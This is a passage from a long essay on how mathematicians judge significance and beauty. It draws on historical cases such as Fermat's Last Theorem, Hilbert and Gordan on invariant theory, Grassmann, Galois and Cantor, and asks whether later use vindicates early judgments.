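His complaint about isolated statements was reasonable. Euler had made a conjecture similar to Fermat's. It implies, for example, that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find a counterexample: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Euler's conjecture is about as easy to state as Fermat's, but it has inspired far less theory.

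By 1900 Fermat's problem had a better reputation. Hilbert still called it "apparently unimportant", but he used it to show how much such a problem can advance mathematics, because work on it had led Kummer to ideal numbers. Hilbert probably gave the problem too much credit, since Kummer was also trying to extend the law of quadratic reciprocity, one of Gauss's own theorems. Even so, Hilbert was praising what people had found while working on the theorem, which was still unproved.

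In the 1980s mathematicians discovered a much closer connection between the theorem and the rest of number theory. Many of them already believed that every elliptic curve with fractions as coefficients arises from a modular form. Gerhard Frey considered the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) that would exist if aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution in positive whole numbers for some prime p of at least 5. This curve seemed too strange to arise from a modular form, and Kenneth Ribet proved in 1986 that it could not. Wiles then proved, with Richard Taylor's help on the last step, that all elliptic curves of a certain kind do arise from modular forms. Frey's curve would have been of that kind, so neither the curve nor the solution can exist.

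A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem in 1900 would have astonished mathematicians, but they would not have had to give up much else. Ribet's proof later tied the theorem to a conjecture central to number theory, so a counterexample would have refuted that conjecture too.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem has not changed since the seventeenth century, and the implication that Ribet proved was already true in 1816. In that sense mathematicians discovered the theorem's connections rather than created them, and Gauss underestimated it because he could not have known about them. But very little follows from Fermat's Last Theorem itself. Number theorists make far more use of the theorem about elliptic curves that implies it, so Gauss was nearly right that Fermat's would end up as a minor corollary, although not of the theory he had in mind. The problem was more significant than the result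 because it gave people a reason to develop ideas that were useful for other things.

The fame of Fermat's problem surely helped produce a theory, and may be why anyone looked for a connection with elliptic curves. But Frey's curve is incompatible with modular forms regardless of that fame, so 350 years of work by talented people would not necessarily have produced a theory from just any problem.

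### Referees, prizes and lists of problems

Journal editors, prize committees and people who compile problem lists have to turn these judgments into decisions. Editors ask referees whether a paper is correct and whether it is important enough for their journal, and they can reject a correct paper as uninteresting. Tao notes that money, time, attention, talent and pages in top journals are scarce, so mathematicians can't treat every contribution as equally important.

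Outside events can influence what an institution rewards. *Voici ce que j'ai trouvé* (Laubenbacher and Pengelley, 2008) describes how the physicist Ernst Chladni caused a sensation in Paris in 1808 with the patterns that form on vibrating plates. At Napoleon's urging, the Academy offered a prize for a mathematical explanation. It extended the competition twice and in 1816 gave the prize to Sophie Germain, though it still considered her solution incomplete and did not publish it. It then offered its prize for Fermat's Last Theorem.

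A list of problems can also be partly self-fulfilling. Hilbert's 23 problems greatly influenced twentieth-century mathematics, but being on the list attracted talented people to a problem, and their work made it matter more. So the list's success is better evidence of Hilbert's taste where the solutions were useful to people who did not care about the list.

The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Tao that mathematics could have separate prizes for exposition, creativity and so on, and different journals for different kinds of achievement. A committee would then not have to compare a brilliant survey with a brilliant counterexample, although someone would still have to decide how much money each prize deserves.

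There is little direct evidence of how far referees agree about the importance of mathematical papers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research on trust and testimony among mathematicians, who rely on each other to check proofs and often use results they haven't proved themselves, but this trust mainly concerns correctness. The cubic-equation experiment doesn't help much either, because its judges agreed closely about nine short arguments they could all fully understand, while a referee has to guess how a new result will affect a whole field.

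Tao's list gives a reason to expect referees to disagree. Two referees could agree that a paper has a powerful technique and an unexciting theorem, but make opposite recommendations because they weigh these qualities differently. Agreement might also be hard to interpret, because editors usually choose referees who know the paper's subject. Two combinatorialists may both admire a paper that a geometer would consider only a puzzle. Gowers worries about such differences in taste when mathematicians from one culture make decisions about the careers of people from the other.

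### Is significance only prestige?

A sceptic might say that mathematicians call a problem significant when prestigious people work on it, and that their stated criteria are rationalisations. Gowers gives this some support, writing around 2000 that theory-building subjects were much more fashionable than combinatorics. He expected that many applications of combinatorics would not impress a differential geometer, and that even those in number theory would be to the "wrong sort" of number theory.

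Computer searches have a similar problem, according to *Varieties of mathematical understanding* (2023). One of its examples is Keller's conjecture, which holds that if identical cubes fill a space without gaps or overlaps, two of them must share a whole face. The conjecture is about geometry, but a computer search settled the last open case, in seven dimensions, so mathematicians can easily dismiss the result as computer science.

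Yet the same work reports that the status of combinatorics rose after the turn of the millennium because of impressive results, including Green and Tao's theorem on primes. If significance were only prestige, it would be hard to explain how a field could gain it by proving theorems. The sceptic can answer that prestigious mathematicians already cared about the primes, and that Gowers and Tao both won Fields Medals. So combinatorialists did earn respect through good work, but it helped that some of that work answered questions mathematicians outside the field cared about.

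Germain's early career is a better test, because she first showed her work to leading mathematicians under a false name. The École Polytechnique in Paris did not admit women, so in the 1790s she sent Joseph-Louis Lagrange comments on his lectures under the name of a student there, Antoine-August LeBlanc. Lagrange praised them before he knew who had written them. In 1804 she wrote to Gauss under the same name. Gauss told Olbers the next year that LeBlanc's letters were part of what had tempted him back to number theory. He learned her identity only in 1807. The false name protected her from prejudice against women, but it carried no prestige, so Lagrange and Gauss must have been responding largely to what they read.

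Her later work on Fermat's Last Theorem got much less attention. She planned to show, for each prime exponent, that infinitely many primes would have to divide one of the numbers in any solution. For the exponent 3, one such prime is 13. Cubes that aren't multiples of 13 leave a remainder of 1, 5, 8 or 12 when divided by 13, and no two of these remainders are consecutive, so in any solution of x³ + y³ = z³, 13 must divide x, y or z. Only finitely many primes can divide a given number, so infinitely many primes like 13 would rule out a solution.

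Germain never found an infinite supply, and she proved that there isn't one for the exponent 3. But her methods were good enough that other mathematicians later rediscovered several of them. For a long time, people knew this work only from an 1823 footnote in which Adrien-Marie Legendre credited her with one theorem. Laubenbacher and Pengelley found from her manuscripts that the theorem was a small part of a much larger programme. She hadn't published the rest, so hardly anyone could read it and judge its merits. Both researchers blame her isolation, which was largely due to her position as a woman.

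An outsider can get a fair hearing more easily when the problem is already famous. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Mathematicians had long wanted a result like this, and the *Annals of Mathematics* accepted his paper within weeks. The referees had to check a difficult proof, but they already knew the question mattered. An unknown author with an unfamiliar question also has to persuade them of that.

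In a comment on Woit's post, the mathematician Peter Shor wrote that a connection with another area is almost the only sure sign he can think of that a line of research was worthwhile. This kind of evidence is fairly resistant to fashion, because people who borrow a theorem to solve their own problem need it to work, whatever they think of the field it came from. But referees usually have to judge a theorem before anyone has had time to use it in another area.

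## What do changes in mathematical taste show?

Referees judge a paper by the taste of their own time, and taste changes. Mathematicians now admire some work that their predecessors disliked and have lost interest in other work that earlier generations admired. They may have learned something new about the mathematics or want something different from it. They may also be following fashion, or the people who control jobs and journals. These causes often act together, so it helps to look for each in particular cases.

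### Invariant theory and theology

Much of nineteenth-century algebra was about invariants, which are quantities that stay the same under certain changes of variables. For example, in x² + 6xy + 5y², half the middle coefficient is 3, and 3² − 1 × 5 = 4. Replacing x with x + y turns the expression into x² + 8xy + 12y². The coefficients are different, but 4² − 1 × 12 is still 4. In general, b² − ac is an invariant of ax² + 2bxy + cy², and all the other invariants of this expression are polynomials in b² − ac.

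Mathematicians wanted to know whether a finite list of basic invariants was always enough. *About Gordan's algorithm for binary forms* (2014) describes how Paul Gordan, the "king of invariant theory", proved in 1868 that a finite list was enough for expressions in two variables. His proof gave a way to find the list, and he soon calculated the lists for degrees five and six. But twenty years later he still could not extend the proof to more variables, according to *The life and work of Major Percy Alexander MacMahon* (2016).

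In 1888 Hilbert proved that a finite list exists for any number of variables, without finding one. He first showed that any collection of polynomials, even an infinite one, contains finitely many from which we can build all the others by multiplying them by suitable polynomials and adding the results. He then used a process that turns the multipliers into invariants. Since each multiplier has a lower degree than the invariant it helps to build, repeating the argument eventually leaves only the chosen invariants and constants. The first step gives no method for choosing the polynomials. Similarly, any collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member, even if nobody knows how to find it.

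According to a famous story, Gordan cried out that this was not mathematics but theology. Weyl repeated the story in 1944 in *David Hilbert and His Mathematical Work*. The earliest known record is a 1914 obituary of Gordan, written about 25 years after the event. *On cyclic invariants of the free associative algebra* (2026) points out that it isn't clear whether he said it, or whether he meant it as criticism, praise or a subtle joke.

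Gordan did criticise Hilbert's proof in his referee's letter to Felix Klein, complaining that Hilbert "thinks it suffices that no one contradict his proof" (quoted on a bookseller's page, Lynge's *Without Doubt This Is the Most Important Work on General Algebra*). This is mainly an objection to how Hilbert presented his argument. doc.surf's *Paul Gordan*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, calls Gordan's supposed opposition a myth and reports that he encouraged Hilbert and simplified the proof. Gordan published a paper titled *Ueber einen Satz von Hilbert* ("On a theorem of Hilbert's") in 1893.

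Still, explicit calculation did lose favour. Kung and Rota write in *The Invariant Theory of Binary Forms* (1984) that people pronounced invariant theory dead at the turn of the century. New knowledge explains much of this, because Hilbert had answered the main question. He also partly met Gordan's demand for a construction. For an expression of degree n in three variables, he showed that one could start from invariants whose weight, a measure of their size, is at most 9n(3n + 1)⁸. For degree 4 this limit is about 29 billion, so the calculation was finite but far too long to do by hand.

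Mathematicians' aims were changing too. Gordan wanted the formulas, while many algebraists after Hilbert cared more about general structure. Hilbert's theorem about collections of polynomials became a foundation of algebraic geometry.

Hilbert's personal influence is harder to assess. Weyl remembered a mathematician telling Hilbert, "You have forced us all to consider important those problems which you considered important." Hilbert also had institutional power. *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (Glasman, 2026) describes his struggle with the intuitionists, who rejected existence proofs that gave no construction. Hilbert removed their leader, L. E. J. Brouwer, from the board of the journal *Mathematische Annalen* in 1928, but that was far too late to explain the decline of invariant theory.

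Fashion may have mattered more to one technique, the symbolic method. It treats ax² + 2bxy + cy² as if it were a square, (px + qy)², so that p² stands for a, pq for b and q² for c. A second pair of symbols, r and s, works the same way, with r² standing for a, rs for b and s² for c. Squaring ps − qr gives p²s² − 2pqrs + q²r², which translates into ac − 2b² + ca, or −2(b² − ac), so the method produces the invariant in one line.

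Charles Fisher's 1966 study *The death of a mathematical theory* describes the decline of invariant theory. A critical reviewer of the study argued that other fields absorbed essential parts of the theory, but that mathematicians simply forgot its symbolic method. Some of Hilbert's contemporaries regretted losing something so beautiful. The reviewer thought the method's uses were too limited for it to survive, but could imagine a genius adapting it one day. Kung and Rota later made it rigorous and used it in new proofs. Calculation became attractive again once computers could do it, and by 2001 constructive invariant theory had made a strong comeback. In *The Theory of Invariants and Interaction Symmetries*, Dowker (2001) credits the comeback largely to computer algebra and to applications such as image recognition.

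### Functions without derivatives

A function has no derivative at a sharp corner of its graph, because the graph has no single slope there. Many mathematicians in the early nineteenth century assumed that a continuous function could lack a derivative only at exceptional points. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented the Berlin Academy with a continuous function that has no derivative anywhere.

Teiji Takagi published a simpler one in 1903. It starts with a zigzag whose height at each point is the distance to the nearest whole number, so its slope is 1 or −1 between corners. Takagi added a zigzag half as high with twice as many teeth, then one a quarter as high with four times as many, and so on forever. The heights shrink so quickly that the total is a continuous function. But every zigzag is as steep as the first, so each one raises or lowers the slope between neighbouring corners by 1. Slopes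 that keep changing by 1 never settle on a value, so the finished graph has no slope at any point.

In 1893 Charles Hermite wrote to his fellow mathematician Thomas Stieltjes that he turned away in fright and horror from the lamentable plague of functions without derivatives. Poincaré complained in *Science and Method* (1908) that logic sometimes creates monsters. He wrote that people used to invent functions for some practical purpose, but now invented them to find fault with their fathers' reasoning.

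These functions are now standard objects, in large part because of new knowledge. In 1923 Norbert Wiener gave a mathematical model of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Ten years later, he, Raymond Paley and Antoni Zygmund proved that, with probability 1, a path in this model has no derivative anywhere. Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz had shown in 1931 that, in a precise sense, most continuous functions have no derivative anywhere, so the smooth ones that Hermite preferred are the exceptions.

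Mathematicians' aims had changed even before these discoveries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reacted against unreliable methods in the calculus by banning intuitive reasoning from analysis. People who want to know exactly which assumptions a theorem needs have reason to value a strange counterexample, even if it has no other use.

Taste may also have changed simply because the mathematicians who welcomed the monsters gained more influence. The historian Herbert Mehrtens divided mathematicians around 1900 into moderns, such as Hilbert, who treated mathematics as a self-sufficient formal language, and counter-moderns, such as Klein and Poincaré, who wanted to ground it in intuition. The moderns had great influence at Göttingen, then a leading centre of mathematics. But historians dispute this division, as *Exploring Felix Klein's Contested Modernism* (Heinig, Katz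 and colleagues, 2024) describes. Gray (2024), in *Poincaré and counter-modernism*, thinks Poincaré is especially hard to fit into it.

Poincaré objected that the functions served no purpose. Wiener's work gave them a use in physics, which a victory for the moderns wouldn't have done, so Poincaré could have changed his mind about them without changing his standards. Hermite's horror is harder to answer this way, since he may have disliked the functions whether or not they were useful.

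### From the slums to the prizes

Combinatorics had a low status for much of the twentieth century. Kung (2024) reports in *Gian-Carlo Rota* that, as a student at Princeton, Rota rebelled against the conventional wisdom that mathematics was better "the closer it came to Germanic number theory". Mathematicians still repeat a remark, usually attributed to the topologist Henry Whitehead, that graph theory, the part of combinatorics that studies points joined by lines, was the slums of topology. This evidence is anecdotal, and Rota championed combinatorics, but it agrees with Gowers's complaints about the field's status around 2000.

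Computers gave people new reasons to care about graphs, which can represent road networks, circuits and timetables. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that a fast method for any one of 21 problems, many of them about graphs, would lead to fast methods for all the others. Computer scientists needed to understand these problems regardless of what topologists thought of them.

Mathematicians also discovered unexpected connections. The number of ways to colour the corners of a square with q colours, so that corners joined by a side differ, is q⁴ − 4q³ + 6q² − 3q. If we ignore the minus signs, the coefficients 1, 4, 6 and 3 rise and then fall. In 1968 Ronald Read conjectured that, for any graph, the coefficients never fall and then rise. June Huh proved this in a 2012 paper using algebraic geometry, and in 2022 he won a Fields Medal for this and related work.

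Prizes can raise a field's status as well as reward its achievements. Szemerédi won the Abel Prize, another of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2012, and László Lovász and Avi Wigderson shared it in 2021 for work linking discrete mathematics and computer science. Links with prestigious subjects such as algebraic geometry may have helped combinatorics too, but they don't explain the demand from computing. Knowledge, aims and prestige all changed over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

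### Does success make mathematics beautiful?

The philosopher James McAllister has proposed a general explanation of how taste changes, which he calls the aesthetic induction. He developed it for science. Scientists notice which features their successful theories have had, such as symmetry or being easy to picture, and come to find those features beautiful. The more successful the theories with a feature have been, the more weight scientists give it.

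His main example is quantum mechanics. *Mathematical Beauty and the Evolution of the Standards of Mathematical Proof* describes how nineteenth-century physicists had done well with theories that let them picture what was happening. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg's version of quantum mechanics offered no picture, and many physicists found it repulsive. They welcomed Erwin Schrödinger's version partly because it seemed to bring pictures back, though it turned out not to. By the 1960s the theory had been so successful that physicists had stopped demanding pictures, and some began to call it beautiful.

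McAllister conjectures that mathematical taste works the same way, with usefulness taking the place of experimental success. Mathematicians were at first repelled by negative, irrational and imaginary numbers, but came to admire them as they proved useful. He predicts that computer-assisted proofs will eventually gain acceptance too, and change people's ideas of beauty and understanding.

Functions without derivatives fit this theory fairly well, since people came to accept them as they found uses for them. The symbolic method fits less well, because some mathematicians went on admiring it after Hilbert's methods had overtaken it. McAllister could reply, though, that tastes take time to change.

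Montano (2013) makes a stronger objection in *Beauty in science*. A proof by cases divides a problem into several possibilities and deals with each separately. Euler, Gauss and many others got important results by methods like this, so according to the aesthetic induction, mathematicians should have grown to like them. Yet Hardy wrote that a real mathematician tends to despise such proofs. Simplicity, meanwhile, has remained popular since ancient Greece. Since computer-assisted proofs usually work by cases, Montano doubts that success will make them beautiful.

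McAllister could reply that proofs by cases establish theorems without explaining them, so they succeed only partly. This is plausible, but it weakens his theory, because if success includes explaining a theorem well, mathematicians need some taste before they can tell which work has succeeded.

Montano suggests instead that experience can change our preferences only within limits, some of them inborn. People can learn to like many foods, but they are born liking sweetness and disliking bitterness. Blåsjö, in *A Definition of Mathematical Beauty and Its History*, goes further and applies one definition of beauty throughout history. He thinks a proof is beautiful if we can grasp it as a whole and still see the role of every detail. On this view, the standard could stay the same while mathematicians learned to grasp new kinds of proof.

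### From changing taste to subjective taste

Historical changes in mathematical taste suggest an argument that it is subjective. Mathematicians have judged the same work in opposite ways at different times. The work did not change, so the difference must have come from the judges. If they had all been responding to a fact about its value, they should have agreed. People make a similar argument from changing moral beliefs.

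The last step is too quick, because people who are still learning will also disagree with their predecessors. Hermite, for example, didn't know what Wiener and Banach would prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Roi Wagner's view that before about 1900, mathematicians agreed much less about which proofs were valid. Few people would conclude that validity was a matter of taste until then. But Wagner thinks agreement improved because mathematicians could settle disputes by formalizing part of an argument. They have no comparable way to settle disputes about beauty or importance, so the comparison shows only that mathematicians can disagree about a question that has a right answer.

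Suppose two groups of mathematicians work apart for a century and then read all of each other's work. If taste responds to the mathematics and both groups want similar things from it, their judgments should move closer together, and each group should be able to say what it had missed. Most changes in taste would follow new results or tools. If taste is only fashion, the groups' tastes should drift apart while they are separate, and reading each other's theorems shouldn't bring them back together. The groups might still come to agree if one took over the other's jobs and journals.

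The aesthetic induction predicts something in between. Each group would learn to admire whatever had worked for it, so their tastes could differ for a long time if their early successes were different. If the groups shared their results, their tastes would slowly converge as they built up a common record of success.

We can't run this experiment, and the British and Chinese mathematicians who agreed about beautiful equations had learned much of the same mathematics. The three historical cases give some support to the idea that learning changes taste. Explicit calculation fell out of favour after a major theorem and returned with computers, and opinions of functions without derivatives improved as people discovered more about them. But these changes also involved new aims, and knowing the same theorems wouldn't make someone who wants formulas agree with someone who wants general structure.

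### Histories by the winners

Even random drift can look like progress to the people at the end of it. Suppose a community's taste moves one step to the left or right each decade, at random. The typical distance between its past taste and today's, in steps, is the square root of the number of decades between them: five steps for 25 decades ago, three for nine decades ago, and one for a decade ago. Mathematicians looking back would see their predecessors getting closer to what they now consider the right view, although each change was random.

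Historians can strengthen this impression by choosing which earlier mathematicians to discuss. Gray notes that leading mathematicians in and around Göttingen promoted their own idea of pure mathematics and traced it back through predecessors they favoured. He also worries that he and Mehrtens paid too little attention to applied mathematics and analysis in their histories of modernism. A historian who treats one part of mathematics as the whole will find that mathematicians converged on it, because the history leaves out those who worked on other parts.

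The story about Gordan has a similar problem. Weyl, who went to Göttingen at eighteen and resolved to read everything Hilbert had written, later told it as a clash between an old formalist and a new epoch. The conflict looks less dramatic in Gordan's letter and his 1893 paper.

Revivals are some evidence that mathematical taste is not just fashion, because people returned to work that the winners had discarded. But the champions of revived work also write its history. Rota (2001), a champion of invariant theory, claims in *What is invariant theory, really?* that only complex analysis has shaped mathematics as profoundly and for as long. We also hear mainly about neglected work that somebody rescued, as with Cantor, Grassmann and Galois. The histories leave out any equally good ideas that disappeared for lack of a champion, and most of the bad ideas that people once admired. A fairer test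 would start with judgments that mathematicians wrote down at the time, in letters, referees' reports and lists of problems, and follow all of them, including those about work that is now forgotten.

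## How does later use vindicate a mathematical judgment?

Judgments of fruitfulness are probably the easiest of mathematicians' written judgments to check later, because they predict that an idea will lead to further results, including some that nobody designed it for. Such a judgment receives delayed vindication if others dispute it and later work confirms it.

### How a definition can be right

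Later use seems to matter more when mathematicians judge definitions than when they judge theorems. Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, points out that they treat finding the "proper" definition of something as an advance in knowledge. One sign of a proper definition is that it supports results with significant consequences. Tappenden judges significance mainly by whether a consequence helps explain why something is true.

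His main example comes from quadratic reciprocity, the theorem of Gauss's that Kummer wanted to extend. We call 5 a square modulo 11 because 4² = 16 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11, and 11 is a square modulo 5 because 11 and 1² both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. For any two different odd primes p and q, p is a square modulo q exactly when q is a square modulo p, unless both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In that case, exactly one is a square modulo the other. For example, 7 is a square modulo 3, but 3 isn't a square modulo 7.

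Legendre's symbol (n/p) equals 1 if n is a square modulo p, −1 if it isn't, and 0 if p divides n. With this symbol, the whole theorem fits on one line:

(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

Dirichlet used a slightly more general version of the symbol to reduce one of Gauss's proofs from eight cases to two. But this looks like a trick, because it only moves the cases into the definition. Tappenden remarks that we could likewise produce a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn by inventing a word that means "milkshake or Saturn".

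He argues that later mathematics showed the symbol was more than a trick. The symbol respects multiplication. For example, 3 and 5 both have the value −1 modulo 7, and their product, 15, has the value 1. In the 1920s Emil Artin proved a much more general reciprocity law, which uses a function now called the Artin symbol. In the special case of quadratic reciprocity, this function is the Legendre symbol. Artin's law also answered a question on Hilbert's 1900 list and helped explain why two apparently unrelated primes should be connected, which a generalisation contrived only to include the formula need not do.

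Mathematicians can also find a better definition of a familiar word. The school definition of a prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Primes can also be defined as the whole numbers above 1 that, whenever they divide a product, divide at least one of its factors. These definitions agree for whole numbers but disagree for numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. There, 2 still fits the school definition, ignoring signs, but it divides 6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) without dividing either factor. Number theorists chose the definition about products because the most significant facts about primes turned out to depend on that property.

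Some justifications for a definition don't depend on later results. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, studied definitions of randomness and found several kinds of justification, including that a new definition removes a redundant condition from an older one. Mathematicians can check whether the condition is redundant as soon as someone proposes the new definition.

### A book sold as waste paper

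In 1844 Hermann Grassmann, a schoolteacher in Stettin, published his theory of extension, an algebra for calculating directly with arrows, areas and volumes. Let e₁ be an arrow one unit long pointing east, and e₂ one pointing north. Grassmann's "outer product" follows the rules e₁e₁ = 0, e₂e₂ = 0 and e₂e₁ = −e₁e₂. So

(3e₁ + e₂)(e₁ + 2e₂) = 6e₁e₂ + e₂e₁ = 5e₁e₂,

and 5 is the area of the parallelogram with these two arrows as sides. Two arrows along the same line give 0, as they should. The same rules work in any number of dimensions.

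August Möbius, whose research was fairly close to Grassmann's, didn't fully understand the book and declined to review it. According to Merz (1906), in *The Scientific Spirit in England*, the first edition was sold as waste paper and Grassmann waited twenty years for any attention. In 1847 the Prussian education ministry asked Kummer about a prize essay in which Grassmann had used related ideas. Kummer found "commendably good material expressed in a deficient form", which ended Grassmann's hopes of a university post.

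Grassmann rewrote the book in 1862, and mathematicians ignored it again. He wrote in the foreword that even if nobody used the work for another seventeen years or longer, its ideas would one day return, "perhaps in a new form".

Grassmann's ideas did return. *Hermann Gunther Grassmann* (2008) reports that Hermann Hankel discussed the theory in a book of 1867 and Giuseppe Peano developed its geometry in 1888. Élie Cartan later drew on it for his work on differential forms, which are now standard in geometry. Physicists use it too. The quantum state of two electrons changes sign when they swap places, and it would be zero if both were in the same state, which is why two electrons can't share a state. Grassmann gave the same rules for e₁ and e₂ in 1862, before the electron was discovered.

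Other people also arrived at parts of the theory independently. According to MacTutor's *Hermann Günter Grassmann*, Grassmann proved a basic theorem about dimension that is now named after Ernst Steinitz, who published it in 1913. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a similar way of solving equations in 1853, though historians can't establish whether he had seen Grassmann's book. Real rediscoveries are good evidence that an idea was worth having, because someone who has never heard of it can't be following its reputation.

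### Not the truth but the importance

Galois wanted to know which equations can be solved by a formula that uses only arithmetic and roots. He considered the ways to rearrange an equation's solutions that preserve all the relations between them. For example, x⁴ − 10x² + 1 = 0 has the solutions √2 + √3, √2 − √3 and the negatives of both. There are 24 ways to rearrange four things, but only four of them work here: changing the sign of √2, of √3, of both or of neither. Galois called such a collection of rearrangements a group. He showed that a formula exists exactly when the group breaks down into simpler pieces in a certain way. For x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, all 120 rearrangements are allowed and the group doesn't break down in this way, so there is no such formula.

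In 1831 Siméon-Denis Poisson and Sylvestre-François Lacroix told the Paris Academy that Galois's memoir wasn't clear enough for them to judge. They added that his condition for solvability wouldn't be much help in testing a particular equation. The following May, on the eve of the duel that killed him at twenty, Galois summarised his discoveries in a letter to a friend and asked the friend to have Carl Jacobi or Gauss give a public opinion on the importance of the theorems rather than their truth.

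Joseph Liouville published Galois's memoir in 1846. Camille Jordan developed its ideas into a treatise of more than 600 pages in 1870, and universities were teaching the theory by the early twentieth century. Mathematicians now use groups throughout algebra and geometry, and the values of the Artin symbol are elements of Galois groups.

*Évariste Galois and the Social Time of Mathematics* (Ehrhardt, 2011) shows that the Academy ignored or rejected the first submissions of Liouville and Charles Sturm as well as those of Galois, and that getting any report was a good sign. The usual story of a genius whom the Academy failed to recognise is therefore too simple. Liouville became interested in Galois through his own research on differential equations and a dispute with a rival. Early readers rewrote Galois's memoir in incompatible ways, and it doesn't contain what mathematicians now call Galois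 theory. Ehrhardt thinks Galois's writings became landmarks because of what people said about them rather than how people used them.

This makes it harder to credit one memoir with everything that people later built. But the ideas could have been important even if Galois's text mattered less than the legend suggests. According to *Galois, Evariste*, Niels Abel had independently found many of the results that Galois presented to the Academy in 1829. So mathematicians might have developed much of the theory without Galois, which is some evidence that the ideas were important and that he was not indispensable.

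### Counting past infinity

In 1874 Cantor gave a new proof that some real numbers solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The numbers that do solve such equations can be listed, and he had discovered that no list can contain every real number. Liouville had found examples of the numbers that solve none thirty years earlier. Cantor later extended counting beyond the finite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and eventually ω × 2, ω² and ω^ω.

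Kronecker strongly opposed this work. Even Gösta Mittag-Leffler, an editor who had supported Cantor, persuaded him in 1885 to withdraw a paper that Mittag-Leffler thought was about a hundred years too early. Cantor complained that this would have meant waiting until 1984. But he had to wait only about fifteen years, since by 1902 Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue's new theory of length and area relied on the difference between sets whose members can be listed and sets whose members can't.

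The fact that most mathematicians now use the language of sets exaggerates Cantor's success, because someone who writes "the set of primes" doesn't need his infinite numbers. A theorem that Reuben Goodstein published in 1944 is better evidence of his success. It concerns sequences that start with a number written using powers of 2, such as 4 = 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. The next step is to write 26 as 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, change the base from 3 to 4 and subtract 1, which gives 41. The next number is 60, and the sequence keeps growing for an unimaginably long time.

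Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually falls to 0. His proof replaces the base with ω at each step, so 4 becomes ω^ω and 26 becomes ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2. Changing the base from 3 to 4 doesn't affect this infinite number, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Like the positive whole numbers in Fermat's infinite descent, Cantor's numbers can't decrease forever, so the sequence must end. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic isn't strong enough to prove the theorem.

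### As important as the calculus

William Rowan Hamilton was just as confident about quaternions, which he discovered in 1843. These are numbers of the form a + bi + cj + dk, where i² = j² = k² = ijk = −1. In 1851 he wrote that they seemed to him as important for the middle of the nineteenth century as calculus had been for the end of the seventeenth, and he worked on them for the rest of his life.

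Multiplying two arrows as quaternions gives both a number and a new arrow. The physicists Josiah Willard Gibbs and Oliver Heaviside separated these into the dot product and the cross product, which physics students still learn, and after that most people had no need for the full quaternion. *Hermann Gunther Grassmann* reports that Gibbs preferred Grassmann's concepts because they were less limited. Quaternions became popular again in the 1980s, when computer animators found them convenient for describing rotations, and engineers use them to control spacecraft. A judge in 1910 might have called quaternions a failure, and a judge today would probably call them a moderate success, though neither would rank them with calculus.

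Journalists made the same comparison in the 1970s about catastrophe theory, in which the French mathematician René Thom studied how gradual causes produce sudden effects. Suppose a system rests at the largest stable solution of x³ − 3x + b = 0. As b slowly rises to 2, that solution falls to x = 1. It then disappears, and the system has to jump to about −2. Thom showed that, with up to four quantities like b, such jumps can happen in essentially only seven ways.

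Christopher Zeeman applied catastrophe theory to frightened dogs that suddenly attack, prison riots and stock market crashes. In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann objected that many of these models rested on arbitrary assumptions and made few testable predictions. The larger hopes for the theory faded, but physicists still use its mathematics, for example to explain the bright lines that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool.

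Gottlob Frege hoped that his logical notation would help to "carve out" concepts correctly, as well as to secure the truth of propositions. A century later, Corfield considers it very clear in *Philosophy of Real Mathematics* that this has not happened.

Hamilton sounded about as confident as Grassmann, so an inventor's confidence is weak evidence. To know whether anyone's judgment is better evidence, we need a base rate, meaning how often ideas succeed in general. Suppose that experts praise 100 new ideas and 30 of them prove fruitful. Their praise is strong evidence if only three of every 100 ideas they dismiss also prove fruitful, but no evidence if 30 do. Famous cases can't give us these rates, and the successes of Grassmann, Galois and Cantor are poor evidence for expert taste anyway, since leading experts of their time underrated all three.

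### When does a success count?

A later success is good evidence for an early judgment only if someone recorded the judgment beforehand. Without Hamilton's letter comparing quaternions to the calculus, for example, we might now credit him with foreseeing their use in computer animation, when he actually expected something different and much larger.

The later success also must not result from the judgment's own influence. If people use an idea because its inventor is famous, their work partly reflects the fame. Grassmann's case meets this condition well, because he had little fame. Galois's case is mixed, since Jordan found real uses for his ideas, but the romantic story of his life may also have attracted readers.

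Finally, later use vindicates a judgment only if the judgment could have turned out wrong. Zeeman's models were weak in this respect, because one can fit many sudden changes to one of Thom's seven shapes after they have happened. Grassmann's foreword also set no deadline and allowed for his ideas to return in a new form, so nobody could ever have shown that he was wrong. But his rules for multiplying arrows were much more definite, and later mathematicians kept them.

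Gauss's judgment about quadratic reciprocity meets these conditions better. Tappenden quotes him as writing in 1817 that finding new proofs of known theorems about whole numbers is often at least as important as discovering the theorems, partly because the search leads to new truths. Gauss influenced the people who kept looking, but his influence couldn't ensure that they would find anything. Over the next century, their search for more general laws led to Artin's reciprocity law.

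### Does taste certify itself?

Kurt Gödel argued in 1947 that mathematicians could even accept a new axiom because of its fruitful consequences. But if "fruitful" means leading to more mathematics we value, mathematicians may just be using their taste to confirm their taste. Suppose a school of mathematicians studied numbers like 8712, which is a multiple of its own reversal, a property Hardy thought held little interest for mathematicians. The school's members could prove hundreds of theorems about such numbers, admire them all and conclude that the subject is fruitful.

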